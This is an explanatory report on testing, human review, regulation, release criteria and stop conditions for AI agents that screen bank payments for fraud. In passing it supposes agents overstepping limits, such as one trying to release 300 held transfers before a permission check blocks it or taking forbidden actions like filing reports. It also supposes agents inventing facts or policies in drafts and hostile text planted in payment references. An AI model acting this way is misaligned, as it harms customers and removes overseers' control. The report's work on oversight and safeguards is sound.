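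A bank can also have reviewers record a judgement before they see the agent's finding. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Recording the first judgement also lets the bank track every change of mind. Once the bank knows the outcomes, it can count how often the agent's finding led reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer.

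But a first judgement doesn't prevent automation bias. The pathologists and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. Making a first judgement also takes time, because the reviewer has to work through the evidence without the agent's help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. A bank might therefore require a first judgement only for large payments and a random sample of the rest.

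### Override rates and time per case

The override rate is the share of the agent's findings that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect, but a low rate can result from either a good agent or inattentive reviewers. Suppose reviewers correctly override 20 of 1,000 findings. The agent may have made 20 errors and the reviewers caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they missed 80. In practice, some of the overrides will also be mistakes.

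The override rate is more useful alongside results from test cases with planted errors. If overrides halve after a model update but reviewers still catch as many planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If reviewers also catch fewer planted errors, they have probably become less careful.

A very short review can be a sign that the reviewer missed an error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so a ten-second approval of a complicated case is worth rechecking. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been waiting for a page to load or doing something else. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, so submissions probably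 spent much of the extra time waiting in a queue.

Reviewers' own opinions are even less reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Stripe's helpfulness ratings don't measure whether reviewers catch errors.

### Is human review workable?

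Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech on 30 June 2026 that it probably isn't realistic to expect a "human in the loop" (a person who checks or approves the work) every time an agent acts. She was talking about agents that shop and pay for consumers and agents that trade in financial markets, not about fraud screening. She suggested that these agents might need more sophisticated governance and accountability. She also asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

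Some financial firms hold similar views. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and guardrails. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

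The strongest argument for this position is the number of decisions. If each reviewer handled 42 cases a day, the example bank would need about 238,000 reviewers on duty to check all 10 million payments, and about 2,600 to check every alert. People with that many approvals to give would soon stop reading them, and the review would become mostly a formality. A cap on what an agent can release applies to every payment, however tired the staff are. The experiments on rare cancers and hidden faults support this argument, since skilled people missed many errors and often felt sure of their work.

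Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current oversight works badly but want to fix it. They argue that people need to supervise agents while they work, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions and no test before launch can cover every possible sequence of actions. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and practice to keep reviewers' skills fresh. Burges Salmon quotes the FCA's chief executive as also calling for "the right human oversight" of agentic systems.

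The best argument for having a reviewer who can refuse payments is that monitoring often catches errors too late. A bank may discover on Friday that its agent has been releasing payments to a new scam since Monday, and shutting the agent down won't recover the money already sent. A reviewer can stop the first £4,000 transfer, phone the customer and learn something that isn't in any record. Chanda and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 cases where the model was wrong. But a bank's reviewer also needs enough time to investigate and the authority to refuse the payment.

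Nobody seems to have compared human checkpoints with limits and monitoring on the same payments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Breeden objects to relying on a person for every action, which still allows checkpoints on the most consequential ones.

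Whether to review a case like the £4,000 transfer depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose the agent wants to release transfers of which 0.3% are fraudulent, and a review costs £5. If reviewers caught every fraud, review would save more than it cost on transfers above about £1,670. If they caught 70%, like the radiologists in the clinic, the threshold would be about £2,390. At the 39% catch rate of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, it would be about £4,240, so reviewing the £4,000 transfer would cost more than it saved. These thresholds count only the money, and a customer who stands to lose their savings may need the review at a much lower amount.

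## What do regulators expect of testing and human review?

Many laws apply to fraud-screening agents, though few mention them. The law determines how long a bank can hold the £4,000 transfer, who pays if it turns out to be fraud, and sometimes who decides whether to report it. No British, EU or US rule seems to set a maximum error rate for the agent or a volume at which the bank must test it.

Much of what regulators publish isn't binding. A bank can be fined for breaking a statute or a regulator's rule. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator expects banks to meet their duties. Ignoring it isn't an offence in itself, but it can lead to difficult questions from the regulator. Published examples of good practice have even less force, but they show what a bank's supervisor is likely to ask about.

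### How long a bank can hold a payment

Instant transfers in euros leave no time for human review. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, the money must reach the payee within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order, at any hour. Euro-area banks have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. An agent that makes several model calls could easily miss the deadline too, so the classifier and the rules have to decide. The bank can refuse a suspicious transfer and talk to the customer before the customer tries again.

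The same regulation changed sanctions screening for instant transfers. Banks check all their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and again whenever the lists change, instead of checking each transfer. For these transfers, a sanctions agent will be busiest during a list update, so a load test should include one.

British banks have much more time. They normally have until the end of the next business day to complete a transfer, although most transfers arrive within seconds. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. If the £4,000 order arrives on a Thursday, the bank can hold it until the end of the following Wednesday.

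The bank can delay a payment only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must also tell the customer about the delay by then, and can hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police. The regulations don't set a fraud score that counts as reasonable grounds. A blanket hold on every transfer to a new payee would be hard to justify, so the agent's finding should include specific reasons.

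The example bank's growing backlog would exceed even a four-day wait after about 38 days.

British refund rules also affect which payments are worth reviewing. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers tricked into transferring money to a thief, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If a sending bank counts only its own half of the loss, the threshold for a worthwhile review would double from the earlier £1,670 to about £3,330, even though the fraud does just as much harm.

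### Decisions that need a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Freezing an account could have such an effect, though declining a laptop purchase probably doesn't. A bank can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for its contract with the customer, if the law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly agreed. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

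Having a reviewer who approves everything doesn't exempt a bank from Article 22. European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank whose reviewers nearly always follow the agent's finding could face the same argument, so its record of overrides and planted-error tests might matter in court.

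The UK loosened this rule in February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Firms can now make most automated decisions that significantly affect people, provided that they tell the customer and let them contest the decision and get human intervention. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so, as in the EU, having a person rubber-stamp it does not exempt it from the rules.

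In the UK, a firm covered by the money-laundering regulations must normally appoint an individual as its nominated officer, so an AI agent can't hold the post. When staff report a suspicion, the officer has to consider it and decide whether to pass it on to the National Crime Agency. An agent can prepare the case for that decision.

US federal rules require the bank to report suspicious activity but don't specify who inside the bank must decide whether to file a report. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. An agent could complicate this deadline because its finding may give the bank reason to suspect a crime before anyone has read it. New York's transaction monitoring rule, Part 504, is more specific and requires the firms it covers to document who is responsible for deciding which alerts lead to a report.

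A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will apply from July 2027. It allows banks to use AI in checks on customers but requires meaningful human intervention in certain decisions, including those to refuse a new customer or end a customer relationship.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight therefore generally do not apply to an agent that only screens payments for fraud. Annex III also has no separate entry for banks' money-laundering or sanctions screening.

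Despite the exception, the agent could become high-risk if the bank reused its findings to decide who gets a loan. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

A bank outside the high-risk category could still adopt some of the Act's oversight rules. These rules mention automation bias and require systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard their output or stop them.

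### Tests that the law requires

The closest thing to a legal requirement for load testing is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. All but the smallest financial firms must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA's list of tests includes performance, end-to-end and scenario-based tests. A system that decides whether payments leave a bank would probably be covered. Some firms must also have testers attack their live systems at least every three years, and these attacks could usefully include hostile text in a payment reference. But DORA is about whether systems keep working, so an agent could pass every performance test and still close the wrong alerts.

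The FCA's Handbook imposes similar duties in Britain. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* identifies the chapters relevant to AI, including those on risk controls, outsourcing and operational resilience. Under the resilience rules, banks and many payment firms must decide how much disruption to an important service is tolerable, then test whether they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. For a bank that relies on an agent, losing its model supplier on a payday is an obvious scenario to include.

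New York's Part 504 is unusual because it requires firms to test the screening itself. They must test their money-laundering monitoring and sanctions filtering end to end, before and after launch, and a senior officer or the board must certify compliance every year. Starling, which had no record of ever testing its sanctions screening, would have had difficulty certifying compliance. The rule doesn't cover payment fraud.

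British regulators can also penalise individual managers. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) mentions a senior manager who relied on a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent, which matches the case of TSB's former chief information officer. A manager who relies on an AI vendor's assurance that its agent can handle peak volume would take a similar risk.

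### Model-risk guidance

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to check the statistical models they use. British and American guidance now treats agents very differently.

The British guidance, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), took effect in May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and some investment firms if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Payment firms, UK branches of foreign banks and smaller banks without that permission are outside its scope, though the PRA suggests that other firms may find it useful.

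SS1/23's definition of a model seems broad enough to include an agent, since it covers models that produce qualitative output and models supplied by other companies. The Prudential Regulation Authority would then expect the bank to list the agent in an inventory, rate its risk, test it regularly and plan what to do if it performs badly. The people who validate it should have had no part in building it and no stake in its approval. The regulator also treats results that are hard to reproduce as a sign of higher risk, so an agent that changes its verdict between runs, as some did in the consistency tests, would presumably get a high risk rating.

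Firms disagree about how well this works. At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic. Several also said that validation in its current form wouldn't be sustainable, because nobody can fully trace how a complex AI model turns inputs into outputs. Minutes from the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a group chaired by the Bank and the FCA, record a complaint that generative AI often gets a high-risk rating under frameworks such as SS1/23, which makes it hard to keep controls proportionate. The consortium's members recommended testing both the whole system and each part, since a supplier can update one model without changing the others. These are the opinions of people who must comply with the guidance, not official policy.

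In the United States, the corresponding guidance was SR 11-7, from 2011, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other AI models are still covered, which would include a conventional fraud classifier.

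| Part of the workflow | UK: SS1/23 | US: 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Documented controls, and more if the rules are complex and important | Excluded |
| Classifier | Covered | Covered |
| Agent | Apparently covered | Excluded |

The US guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying model-risk principles to money-laundering systems, so a bank using an agent in that area has even less guidance.

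The OCC bulletin rules out criticizing a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even where the guidance applies. KPMG (2026) explains that criticism can still follow if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A US bank whose agent closes alerts that should have led to reports can therefore still face criticism. The agencies also plan to request information about banks' use of AI agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

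In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that include AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The ratings would determine how strict the testing, human oversight and monitoring should be. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final. Guidelines in Singapore aren't law, but the regulator can take them into account when it assesses a firm.

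The Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators but can't bind banks, so any recommendations it makes on agents will matter to a fraud team only if a national regulator adopts them. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities can monitor the adoption of AI, with particular attention to firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

### The FCA's good and poor practice

The most detailed British material on AI is the set of examples the FCA published on 19 October 2026. The set contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It covers AI from suppliers and AI that only supports staff decisions, so it includes agents that only recommend an outcome. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) treats the examples as a guide to what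 the FCA will probably scrutinise.

The National Law Review reports that some firms introduced AI before setting up governance, so they had no clear way to escalate problems. Others accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had to redesign a product after its supplier retired the underlying model. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists the remedies that the FCA favours, including back-up options, low-risk pilots and contracts that give firms notice of model updates. With notice, a bank could rerun its labelled cases before using the new model on real ones.

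The FCA wants meaningful human oversight with clearly defined triggers for escalation, and it warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person to catch a model's mistakes. If reviewers keep correcting the same error, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. A bank's results from planted errors would be useful evidence of whether its oversight is meaningful and whether it relies too heavily on reviewers.

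The FCA hasn't said how much autonomy a fraud-screening agent may have. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, describes five levels of autonomy. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* explains that a person approves key steps at the fourth level and only monitors the AI at the fifth. A human checkpoint on the £4,000 transfer would be level four, and a note to the investigator after the release would be level five. The review describes where the industry may go, and a bank has no duty to choose either level.

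Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, used stronger language in a speech on the same day. According to Legal 500's account, she said firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The account gives no volume or pass mark for such a test. Rusu also said that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Neither a speech nor a set of examples can create a binding duty, so a bank needs to watch for the rules themselves.

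A bank can prepare by logging near-misses now. Suppose an agent misreads a policy and tries to release 300 held transfers, but a permission check blocks every attempt. The attempt shows what would have happened without the check, but a bank that records only losses would have no record of it because no customer lost money.

Regulators may eventually write rules specifically for AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA considers continuous assurance necessary for agentic systems and plans a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability. Breeden, who doubts that a person can check every action, has also signalled a need for AI-specific regulation, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

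### The Bank of England's 2027 stress test

The Bank of England plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. The test will examine how firms and the wider financial sector cope with disruption, not whether firms' fraud agents reach the right verdicts, so a good result would not be evidence that an agent is safe to use.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) says the concern is sophisticated cyber incidents that interrupt services such as payments and account access. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups.

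The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a voluntary, exploratory exercise to which the Bank invites systemically important firms in rotation. The 2026 test is examining the loss of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. That scenario is arguably more relevant to a fraud-screening agent than the AI scenario, since many agents depend on rented models and computers.

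In an earlier test, held in 2022, the Bank asked firms to model corrupted data in a retail payment system. One finding was that firms need ways to limit the harm to customers, such as giving them credit, as well as other ways to make payments. A bank that has to stop transfers because its screening has failed could offer credit or another way to pay to a customer whose rent is due.

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that wouldn't add new rules. According to A&O Shearman, the regulators would expect firms under the draft to test whether they can still recover when something they depend on is compromised, degraded or unavailable. For a fraud team, "degraded" may be the most useful condition to rehearse, because a slow or weakened model can keep returning findings long after it should have been switched off.

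## When is an agent ready for live payments, and what should stop it?

Since no regulator has set a maximum error rate for a fraud-screening agent, each bank has to choose its own, preferably before it sees any test results. Practitioners disagree about what would be good enough. In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute and the FCA held a workshop for more than 30 people from banks, insurers and regulators. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* reports that participants, when polled, expected the most disagreement over what counts as sufficient evidence. Some said firms already have plenty of metrics but don't know what to do with them.

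### What the published studies leave out

A bank has little published research to compare its own results with. For the survey released in July 2026, Gabani searched two research databases in April and May, followed up the references in earlier surveys, and classified 49 relevant sources. Of these, 18 concern fraud and investigation, 14 content moderation, and 17 problems common to both, such as hostile text. Many describe benchmarks or methods rather than working systems.

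The 18 fraud sources gave no clean decision times, evidence of calibration, or dollar cost per decision. Gabani's definitions were strict, so one source's running time for a whole batch didn't count as a time per decision, and another's token count didn't count as a cost.

Gabani proposes a checklist of five kinds of evidence and applies it to the card-fraud agent built by Shuster and colleagues, one of the best-documented systems in the survey:

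| Evidence | What a firm should show | Shuster and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Latency budget | The deadline, and the share of cases that reach the language model | No times |
| Cost per decision | The cost at expected volume, and whether the benefit justifies it | Tokens only |
| Decision threshold | What the software does automatically and what goes to a person | No explicit threshold |
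| Explanation integrity | That rationales rest on real evidence, and that tests can detect invented ones | Checks of relevance and logic in 500 cases |
| Adversarial pressure | What happens under hostile text and poisoned records | No tests |

Gabani considers a system a prototype if it lacks most of this evidence. The checklist is a proposal and sets no pass marks. It also leaves out the effect on reviewers, which Gabani wants firms to report separately.

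Gabani acknowledges weaknesses in the survey. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have classified the sources the same way. The survey has little on payment fraud at banks, and most of its evidence on investigation agents comes from three systems. Gabani also searched specifically for moderation systems in production but not for the speed and cost of fraud systems, which may partly explain why moderation looked better documented.

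In a July check, Gabani found a system for contesting payment disputes that allows up to five attempts within 20 seconds. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) reports 95th-percentile response times below half a millisecond on a single machine without a graphics processor. Agents built on large language models are far slower, so these times don't apply to them.

### How many cases a claim needs

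A test on 1,000 random alerts sounds thorough, but at the example bank those alerts would contain only about 83 frauds. An agent that wrongly closes 3% of frauds has about an 8% chance of making no such mistake:

$$0.97^{83} \approx 0.08$$

If 12 banks each ran this test on an agent that would wrongly close 270 fraud cases a day, about one of them would see a perfect score.

The rule of three, a standard result in statistics, gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

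$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the agent makes no errors on 83 frauds, the bank can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3.6%, or 325 frauds a day. Making no errors on 3,000 frauds would lower that limit to about 0.1%, or nine a day. Finding 3,000 frauds takes about 36,300 random alerts. The example bank raises that many in eight hours, but it has to use alerts old enough to have reliable labels.

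A perfect score is unlikely, since the example agent would make about 90 mistakes in 3,000 frauds. If the bank's limit is 4%, the bank could pass any agent that makes no more than 100 mistakes. An agent with a true rate of 4% would then pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass almost 90% of the time. With a smaller sample, the bank would have to fail more good agents or pass more bad ones.

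The cases also need to be independent. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding whether an agent is ready for use. They don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases, and they keep related cases together when calculating the margin of error. A hundred alerts from one ring of money mules might provide little more evidence than a single alert. 3,000 frauds of all kinds support only a claim about the overall rate, so a claim about romance scams needs enough cases of that type.

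### The release decision

Chatrath and colleagues propose that the bank choose the agent's settings on one set of labelled cases, freeze them, and test them on another set. The agent qualifies only if the conservative end of its estimated performance range meets the target. If the agent fails, the bank can't adjust a threshold and retest on the same cases, because that would fit the threshold to the test.

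A test of the method on medical-record audits covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong. A bank that chose between two agents on accuracy alone could hire many more reviewers than it needed.

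The bank should compare the agent with its existing classifier at the same human workload. The example agent leaves 18,720 alerts for people to review, including 8,730 frauds. The bank could instead send people the 18,720 alerts with the highest classifier scores. If those contained 7,500 frauds, the agent would send reviewers 1,230 more frauds a day. At 20p an alert, the agent would cost about £21,800 a day, which is easy to justify if the average fraud is £600. If the classifier's top alerts contained 8,700 frauds, the agent would add only 30 a day and cost more than it saved.

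The bank should make the same comparison for each type of fraud. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* reports an overall F1 score of 0.867 for spotting suspicious banking sessions, compared with 0.733 for fixed rules. But on account takeovers, the rules scored 1.000 and the agent 0.740. A perfect score for simple rules suggests the test data was unrealistically easy for them. Even so, a bank that saw only the overall scores might switch off rules it still needed.

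Human reviewers should also decide a sample of the same alerts without the agent's help. Participants in the Turing workshop discussed using human performance as a baseline, and this comparison can count for or against putting the agent into live use. For example, a bank might accept an agent that wrongly closes 3% of frauds if its reviewers wrongly close 10%.

Reviewer performance matters even more once the agent is running. Suppose the bank wants to stop at least 80% of flagged frauds. The agent sends 97% of them to reviewers, who then have to catch at least 82.5% of those. At that rate, reviewers would miss about 1,530 frauds a day, compared with the agent's 270. Chatrath and colleagues recommend publishing this kind of minimum catch rate alongside the agent's results. Tests with planted errors can show whether reviewers meet it.

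Overall results can also hide harm to one group of customers. Suppose people who have recently moved to the UK account for 5% of false alerts, and the agent fails to close 20% of theirs instead of the usual 10%. About 1,000 of these customers a day would then wait for a person to review their alerts, instead of about 500, but the agent's overall closure rate would fall only from 90% to 89.5%. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found that firms using AI responsibly test outcomes across different customer characteristics.

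Some failures should block release however good the averages are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes pass-or-fail conditions for such failures. (Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, the US bank regulator.) An agent that investigates money-laundering alerts would fail if it invented any facts in a draft report or tried to close a case, file a report or contact a customer. The best system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* invented policies 2% of the time, so it would fail. An agent that passes may still invent facts, because even after 3,000 cases with no invented facts the true rate could be 0.1%, which is 109 alerts a day at the example bank.

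The example bank's release decision might therefore look like this. The pass marks are illustrations, and the last column separates established practice from proposals.

| Test | Example pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Against the classifier | More fraud found with the same number of reviews | Established for statistical models |
| Against people | No more missed fraud than reviewers working alone | Recommended, but rarely published |
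| Wrongly closed frauds | No more than 100 in 3,000 | Established statistics; the bank chooses the limit |
| Peak load | 99% of findings arrive before the hold expires | Established for payment software |
| Failed components | No alert closed without a finding | Established method, new for agents |
| Customer groups | No group waits for review more than 1.25 times as often as average | FCA good practice; the bank chooses the ratio |
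| Reviewers | At least 82.5% of frauds caught | Proposal |
| Invented facts and forbidden actions | None | Proposal |

A bank also needs someone with the power to refuse to let an agent handle live payments. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says the FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI.

### Raising authority in stages

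An agent that passes these tests shouldn't get full authority at once. Software companies routinely release changes to a few users first and reverse them if something goes wrong. Extending an agent's authority in the same way is mostly a proposal, and much of the writing about it concerns computer operations, not payments.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. After shadow mode, the example bank's agent could draft findings and leave the decisions to people. Next it could place short holds on payments, and then close small, familiar alerts for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. At every stage, people would decide whether to release a large transfer.

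A stage with 1% of alerts includes about 90 frauds a day, so it needs 33 days to reach 3,000 frauds, plus the wait for labels. A stage with 10% of alerts reaches that number in less than four days, plus the same wait.

An agent's ability and its authority are separate matters. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can carry out many-step repairs to a company's data systems on its own. The company still requires a person to approve the consequential steps, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The company can later raise or lower the agent's authority without reassessing its ability. Payments deserve similar caution. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) argues that when an agent's risk is scored, low risk in other areas should never offset its access to payments.

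*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent gain authority over one skill at a time, only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, and lose it automatically if quality falls. This suits fraud screening because a late demotion lets thefts through, which is worse than the extra reviewing time a late promotion requires. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers computer networks, would require good results for a minimum period on every measure, including how often the system has to undo its own actions.

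An agent's official stage may not match its autonomy in practice. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, an agent that needs approval for every action counts as more autonomous if reviewers approve by reflex. A bank could check for this by looking at approval times, how often reviewers edit or reject findings, and how well they catch planted errors. If it finds reflexive approval at the drafting stage, it has little reason to move to the next stage.

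### Conditions for stopping

A bank under pressure can easily talk itself into waiting another day, so it should write down numerical limits before launch. These would suit the example bank, assuming it checks 2% of closed alerts at random:

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Payments released or reports filed without the required approval | 1 | Remove the agent's power to act and close alerts |
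| Alerts closed without a finding | 1 | Reopen them and pause closures |
| Share of alerts closed in an hour | 5 percentage points above normal for that hour | Pause closures while people check a sample |
| Frauds found in the random checks | 15 in a day or 55 in a week | Return to the previous version |
| Frauds caught by reviewers in planted tests | Below 82.5% in a week | Lower caseloads and stop promotions |

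Kill switches and rollbacks are established practice in software, but nobody seems to have published tested limits for fraud-screening agents.

The limits for the random checks are based on a normal count of about 5.4 frauds a day, or 38 a week. Chance alone would trigger either limit only once every few years. If the agent's mistakes doubled, the weekly limit would catch it about 99% of the time, but about 1,900 extra frauds would get through during that week, worth £1.1 million at £600 each. The bank therefore also needs the hourly signal, even though a change in the share of alerts closed can have an innocent cause. The daily limit is for disasters, such as a fivefold rise in mistakes. If reviewers miss some of the frauds in the checks, the normal count will be lower, and the limits should be lower too.

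Stopping the agent can do more harm than leaving it on. Without it, the bank's 446 reviewers could check only about a sixth of the alerts. If the bank used the classifier's ranking to choose which ones, 1,500 flagged frauds a day would go unreviewed. An agent whose mistakes have doubled to 540 a day is still much better than that. The previous version of the agent is a better fallback, provided the bank has kept it ready to run and the fault isn't in something both versions share. But if the agent takes a forbidden action, the bank should remove its power to act, even if the fallback misses more fraud, because the bank doesn't know what the agent will do next.

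The bank can also respond with less than a complete shutdown. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* proposes closer monitoring first, then reduced authority, then isolation, then a controlled shutdown. If the agent is failing only on a new scam, the bank can have people review the alerts that resemble that scam and let the agent continue with the rest.

If each case takes three minutes, about 230 investigations will be unfinished when somebody switches the agent off. Those cases should return to the queue as undecided, with any holds still in place. The bank should rehearse the shutdown at peak load. The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, but restarting it should require a named manager's approval.

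### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and thresholds that was tested. Retesting a model after a major change is established practice in banking, but The Paypers reports that the FCA criticised some firms for not adapting their monitoring as their AI systems changed.

How much to retest is less settled. Hsu and colleagues list it among their open research questions. A reasonable minimum would be:

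| Change | What it may affect | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Verdicts, speed, cost and resistance to attack | The full release test, then shadow mode |
| Prompt | Verdicts and rationales | Labelled cases, hostile text and reviewer tests |
| Tool | The evidence found and the actions possible | Labelled cases, broken components and permissions |
| Threshold | Which cases people see | Stored findings on new labelled cases, plus staffing |

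A threshold change takes the least work to retest. If the bank applies the threshold after the agent has finished, changing it doesn't affect the investigation, so the bank can reuse stored findings instead of running the agent again. Chatrath and colleagues evaluated their review rules this way. A longer prompt or a slower tool also requires another load test.

Hsu and colleagues would have approval of their example anti-money-laundering agent expire after a month, or sooner if something material changes. The example bank could retest on that schedule, but a firm with one-hundredth of its volume would need 33 days just to collect 3,000 frauds. The smaller firm would have to accept a less precise claim or go longer between full tests.

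Strict retesting also conflicts with the need to respond quickly to new fraud. *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, from the British bank Monzo, describes fraud prevention as continuously releasing new controls, which is partly why Monzo redesigned its system. Speakers at the Turing workshop warned that staff may find ways around testing if it is slow. One compromise is a faster route for changes that only send more cases to human reviewers. These changes give the agent no new chance to wrongly close a fraud case, so the bank mainly has to check that its reviewers can handle the extra work.
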